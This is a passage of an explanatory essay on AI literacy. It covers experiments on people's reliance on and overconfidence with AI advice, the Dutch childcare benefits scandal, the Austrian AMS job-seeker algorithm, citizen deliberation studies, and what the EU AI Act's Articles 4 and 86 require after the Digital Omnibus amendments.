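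People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, which Tully and colleagues attribute to a sense of magic. Beliefs that AI was more capable or more ethical did not explain the difference, and neither did lower fear of it. Someone who has no idea how a program could write a poem may find it awe-inspiring and want to try it, while someone who knows about next-word prediction may find it less remarkable. Consistent with this, the difference was most typical of tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities.

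People can be receptive to AI without overrelying on it. In the table of ten questions, the person who follows everything does much better than the person who follows nothing, so an enthusiastic novice with a good chatbot could easily get better results than a well-informed sceptic who never opens it. But if the novice is enthusiastic because AI feels magical, she may be just as keen to use an unreliable system.

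Tully and colleagues point out that demystifying AI may make it less appealing to customers. A company that sells an AI product may therefore have a commercial reason not to teach customers too much about how it works, even if its designers value AI literacy.

### Thinking that one has done well

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues studied a different problem, whether people know how well they have done with AI's help. They had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the law school entrance test. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

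People with higher AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. Someone who has 13 right answers and believes she has 17 will see little reason to check them. This does not mean she used the AI badly, since she may have followed it sensibly without knowing how often it was wrong.

The result is harder to interpret because the literacy scores came from a self-report scale. People who rate their understanding of AI highly may also rate their logic highly, whatever they actually know. The safest reading is that people who think they understand AI tend to overestimate what they achieve with it. A study that tested literacy directly could show whether people who actually know more do the same.

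People don't overestimate themselves in every task. In a study by He and colleagues, participants thought they had judged about 6.5 out of 10 hotel reviews correctly with the AI's help, and the true average was 6.4. They saw only a verdict and some highlighted words, whereas a chatbot writes out an argument for its answer. A persuasive argument might make people feel that they solved the problem themselves, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to test this.

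### Which kinds of knowledge help?

The evidence is weakest for general knowledge of how AI works. The mushroom hunters' lesson did not help them, and the text on ChatGPT mostly made students miss good advice. But these lessons were short. The entire experiment by Pinski and his co-authors took about eight minutes, including the pictures. A school course could have effects that a page of text does not, especially if pupils practised on many systems. The experiments also measured decisions straight after the lesson, so any benefit that takes time to develop would not have shown up.

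Knowing how often a particular system is right looks more promising. The people judging hotel reviews underestimated the AI, and they might have rejected good advice less often if they had known its true success rate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends plain summaries of a model's expected performance, because few people can understand technical benchmark scores. But even a clear figure may not hold for unfamiliar cases, and a user who knows that a system gets two verdicts in ten wrong still can't tell which verdicts those are.

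To judge a particular AI answer, people need evidence about that answer, such as the similar mushrooms shown in the mushroom hunt or the links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Knowledge of the subject may also help, but the findings are mixed. Chiang and Yin's tutorial worked only for people who were good at the task, while knowing about mushrooms made no measurable difference in the mushroom hunt.

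General AI literacy might still lead people to look for such evidence, which most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't do, since they never clicked a link. Researchers could test this by teaching a random half of participants that chatbots can sound fluent and still be wrong, then comparing how many people in each group open the sources and how many questions they answer correctly.

In all of these experiments, people could accept or reject the advice, as the loan officer can. The loan applicant can't overrule the bank's model. A good decision for her would be to spot the misleading entry on her form and ask for a review. General knowledge about AI might help more with that than it did on the mushroom hunt, because she would know that the score depends only on what is in the form.

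## Is it the public's job to understand AI?

The loan applicant needs to know something about AI to spot the misleading entry on her form. But the bank wrote the form and could have asked how long she had done the same work. Teaching the public about AI can protect people like her, and so can making companies and governments take more care.

Supporters of public understanding usually give three reasons for it, all of which appear in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Article 4 AI literacy*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the passage that links AI literacy to getting the greatest benefits from AI, protecting people's rights and safety, and "democratic control". The chatbot user who checks a doubtful answer gets more benefit from AI, and the applicant who contests her score protects her rights. Understanding also supports democratic control, because a voter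 who knows that a person chose the threshold can hold that person's employer responsible for a harsh policy instead of treating it as a computer's finding.

One argument against relying on the public is that individuals see too little of how an AI system treats other people. Suppose a fraud program wrongly flags 1% of citizens with one nationality and 5% of those with two. A mother with two passports receives a letter accusing her of fraud. However much she knows about AI, she can't discover this difference from her own letter, because that requires comparing thousands of cases. She also has a job and children, and deals with many other organisations that use AI, so she has little time to check each one. People similarly rely on engineers and inspectors to check the lifts they ride in.

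### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (Stamboliev, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program between 2013 and 2019 to estimate which childcare benefit claims might be fraudulent. The program favoured Dutch nationals and penalised people with a foreign or second nationality. The authority wrongly demanded money back from thousands of caregivers, many of whom could not contest the demand. Some fell into poverty or lost custody of their children, and the government eventually resigned.

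The officials who used the program could not follow or check its decisions, so many scholars concluded that it should have come with explanations. Stamboliev agrees that explanations might have helped officials notice the bias and stop the program sooner. She doubts that they would have changed much for the parents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. XAI researchers treat an opaque algorithm as a technical fault and transparency as the repair.
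2. The algorithm was only part of what harmed the parents. Officials also interpreted the law strictly, and the government had promised rewards for uncovering fraud. An explanation of a risk score would mention neither.
3. Researchers who make only the algorithm transparent are therefore choosing what stays hidden, such as who wanted the system and why. Stamboliev calls this choice ideological, even when researchers consider their work neutral.
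4. They also write explanations mainly for people who operate a system. Stamboliev cites DARPA's programme, whose intended users had more in common with the tax official than with the parent.
5. A parent who understood her score perfectly would still have needed the power to challenge it.

Stamboliev fears that AI literacy could repeat a mistake of media education, which critics say schools often reduce to operating devices and software. She wants a literacy centred on access to decisions and the ability to resist them. She proposes that citizens have a say before a government adopts a system, perhaps through a public vote or a trial run that they evaluate. Her model is a citizens' assembly in Berlin that drew its members by lot to discuss climate policy. She also wants journalists, activists, academics and the public to form alliances to oppose harmful systems.

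Her example of successful resistance comes from Austria, where the public employment service planned to use the AMS algorithm to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Early tests showed that it disadvantaged women and people over 50, and Stamboliev credits protests by the media, campaign groups and researchers with stopping the project. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) write in *Information That Matters* that it was instead put on hold in 2021 because of privacy objections. Both accounts may be true, since protests can lead to legal objections, but the case doesn't show that protest alone would have been enough.

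Stamboliev also acknowledges that she is speculating about what explanations would have done for the officials and parents in the Netherlands. Her point about the strict law and the rewards is stronger. Even with a perfectly transparent program, officials could have kept demanding money under the same rules.

### What someone needs to know to object

A person with a right to object still needs to know what to object to. An official can easily dismiss a letter in which the accused mother says the computer is unfair, but if she writes that the program counted her second nationality against her, a court can examine whether it did and whether the law allows this. To make that complaint, she has to know that the program had inputs and that nationality was one of them.

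Stamboliev accepts much of this. She thinks people should have a basic understanding of a public system's design, purpose and effects, and that the system's opponents need XAI to show its inner workings. But she rejects the idea that such knowledge is enough. The loan applicant's case supports her. If the bank had not offered a review, the applicant would have understood the problem but still not have had a loan.

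Not everyone needs the same knowledge, either. Journalists were the first to draw attention to the bias in the Dutch program, and a parent could benefit from their work without understanding machine learning. But she would be unlikely to contact a journalist if she believed computers can't discriminate. A society might manage with a few people who can investigate AI systems and many who know enough to suspect that something has gone wrong.

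### Moving responsibility to the user

Teaching the public about AI can also give its makers an excuse. A company that has taught its customers about AI's mistakes may argue that the customers should have caught them.

Suppose that each year 1,000 of the toy bank's applicants have done their current kind of work for longer than they have worked for their current employer. The bank could offer them a lesson about its model. If 400 took it and half of those then spotted the problem with the form, 200 people would benefit. If the bank rewrote the question instead, all 1,000 would benefit, including those who have never thought about AI. The lesson would probably miss many of the people who need it most, since less educated Americans were much worse at recognising AI in Pew's 2022 survey.

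It is already hard to say who caused an AI system's failure, because so many people contribute to the system. Stamboliev cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who calls this the problem of "many hands", and adds that people can use it to escape responsibility. If governments expect the public to catch errors, others can also blame the victims for missing them.

This is a good argument against replacing safeguards with education, but a weak one against education itself. A hospital can teach patients to check their tablets and still be liable for a wrong dose. Responsibility for preventing an error depends largely on who is able to prevent it. The bank could easily have fixed its form. A chatbot's maker can reduce invented answers but can't yet eliminate them, so users need to know that they have to do some of the checking.

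### What do affected people want to know?

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, most of them job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people or care workers. Each heard about either the AMS algorithm or a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. They could question a researcher for 30 minutes before they had to vote, as if in a small referendum, on whether to introduce the system. Halfway through the questioning, the researcher gave them a list of questions about AI from developers and designers.

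| Category | Questions asked | What they covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System specifications | 187 | Which facts the system considers, what it can do, its errors, how it works |
| Usage | 89 | Operating it, its effect on relations between people, how it fits into an organisation, cost |
| Context | 69 | Its purpose, how it would be introduced, who is responsible, whether it is right |
| Data | 43 | The training data, its source, privacy |

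Almost half of the questions (48%) concerned the system's specifications, but only 57 of these were about mechanism, such as how the system learns and which algorithm it uses, and participants took most of those 57 word for word from the list. Of the rest, 51 were about errors, limits and reliability, 34 about what the system could do, 31 about the facts it considered and 14 about the meaning of technical terms. Participants also asked many of the questions about data only after seeing the list. One job-seeker read a question about training data and replied, "I don't understand the 'trained' part. That's just an input, isn't it?"

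People's questions depended heavily on the system. Of the 31 questions about which facts a system considered, 28 were about the AMS algorithm, and people asked most of them before they saw the list. Of the 31 questions about how to operate a system, 30 were about the wristband. For example, people asked whether the wearer could shower with it. People may be most curious about how a system reaches its results when it judges them.

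Only four questions were about who was responsible for introducing the system, compared with 18 about its purpose. Schmude and colleagues do not count questions about correction and appeal separately, but a job counsellor asked about options for correction, and a job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. Eight people asked about data privacy or misuse.

The number of questions about a topic is a poor guide to its importance. One question may be enough to find out who is responsible, while someone who wants to know how age, education and nationality affect a score may need to ask three. Participants were also voting on a system that had not yet been introduced, and someone it had just refused help would probably ask more about appealing. The counts are also approximate, since those for separate topics within "context" add up to 78 instead of 69.

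Some people did not want to judge the system themselves. One job-seeker asked whether the researcher would have voted for it. Others said they probably wouldn't care about such a system even if it made decisions about them, because it didn't interest them or they thought their opinion would change nothing. Schmude and colleagues compare this to "civic ignorance", a political science term for people's lack of interest in laws that affect them, which is common even among political experts. They suggest working with organisations that already help people with money or legal problems, so that people facing an AI decision could turn to an adviser they trust.

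### Deliberating alone and in groups

Giving citizens a say before a government adopts a system makes sense only if lay people can discuss it properly. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) explored this with 43 people, 12 working alone and 31 in eight groups. Participants could consult 36 short explanations of the AMS algorithm, printed on separate sheets and sorted into the same four categories. They used these to answer four questions about Harald, a fictional job-seeker, including whether he could correct his data and whether he could appeal. They also voted on whether Austria should introduce the algorithm.

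Participants requested explanations of context most often, and valued those about the algorithm's political background and job-seekers' inability to contest decisions. But they also considered the weights it gave to different facts especially important. One social counsellor had supported the algorithm until seeing that it favoured men over women and took caring duties into account only for women. Two other members of the group then also changed their votes from yes to no. Another group noticed that the algorithm gave a woman with a degree who was looking for work in IT a 30% chance of employment, and a man with only compulsory schooling who worked in cleaning a 52% chance.

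These groups could argue about discrimination because the explanations showed them how the algorithm treated particular facts. Stamboliev is right that explaining an algorithm doesn't settle who should have power over it, but in these discussions the participants based their political arguments on details of the algorithm.

Seven of the eight groups and ten of the 12 individuals voted against the algorithm. The one group that voted for it consisted of four retired volunteers, three of whom had opposed it at first. They had paid little attention to the weights. One remarked that the algorithm would no longer affect them, and switched to yes so that the group could agree, without changing his or her mind. A citizens' panel could reach a decision in the same way.

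The people who worked alone correctly answered about 3.2 of the four questions about Harald on average, compared with 2.2 for those in groups and about 1.7 expected from guessing. Individuals often worked out Harald's exact score, which none of the groups did. However, Schmude and colleagues did not assign people to the two settings at random. The individuals had 40 minutes for the explanations and questions, while the groups had 30. Eleven of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. The individuals' better results may therefore have little to do with working alone.

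Two groups were made up of job-seekers, whom the algorithm would have scored. They averaged 1.5 correct answers, no better than guessing, and often gave up. One member said "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the texts to letters from a court. Schmude and colleagues blame the design of the explanations and the mood in these groups, and recommend developing explanations with the people affected. If a government used similar materials for a public consultation, the people most affected might contribute less than everyone else.

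### What European law requires

The AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes people who are subject to AI systems. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, quotes it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow "providers, deployers and affected persons" to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. According to the Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and release them under their own name. Deployers use AI systems for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A loan applicant who is subject to an AI system is an affected person, but she doesn't deploy it, so only the part of the literacy definition about awareness really fits her.

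Article 4 turns the definition into a duty but does not cover her. It has applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced its wording on 27 July 2026. Her entitlement is in Article 86, which the Omnibus did not amend.

| | Article 4, original wording | Article 4, since 27 July 2026 | Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers, with support from the European Commission and national governments | Deployers |
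| Who benefits | Staff and others who operate AI on their behalf | The same people | A person subject to certain decisions |
| What they get | Measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, as far as possible | Measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for anyone | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Omnibus says the change was made because a strict duty does not suit every organisation and burdens smaller companies in particular. The practical difference may be modest, because the original article only required companies to do their best. *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the training platform AI Campus, welcomes the new wording as pragmatic and points out that literacy measures are still mandatory.

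Under both versions, companies must take into account the people on whom they will use AI. The bank should therefore consider its applicants when it trains its loan officer, but it doesn't have to teach the applicants anything. Data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI* still presents Article 4 as a key milestone. The introduction to the Omnibus mentions lifelong AI literacy for affected people, starting in school, and suggests that governments draw on competency frameworks such as the one for schools. But it creates no duty towards any particular person an AI system has scored.

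Article 86 does create one. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer if:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes most credit scoring;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree; and
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

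The bank might have to tell the applicant that a model estimated her chance of repaying, that its software compared this estimate with a threshold, and that her debts and short time in the job counted against her. Article 86 does not specify whether she would learn the threshold or anything about past borrowers. It also does not give her a right to a review, which is how she got the loan. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that make explanations "actionable" and link them to enforcement and redress.

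Someone also has to tell people that the right in Article 86 exists. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, is about this article and includes a glossary and an information sheet for consumers. This is AI literacy material for affected people, but it came from a government project, and Article 4 would not require a bank to produce anything similar.

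Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some fully automated decisions. The toy bank's software refuses applicants automatically, so the applicant may be able to rely on that regulation. Article 86 should add most to existing rights when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's score.

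It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a page that predates the Omnibus, gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the Omnibus did postpone, until 2 December 2027, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and the duty to tell people when such a system is involved in a decision about them. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense, though an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring.

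Even after December 2027, the Act might not apply to the bank's existing model. As amended, it covers operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a bank could keep its old model and never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities, however, have a fixed deadline. If the Dutch tax authority were still using its program and the Act classed it as high-risk, the authority would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if it had not changed the design.
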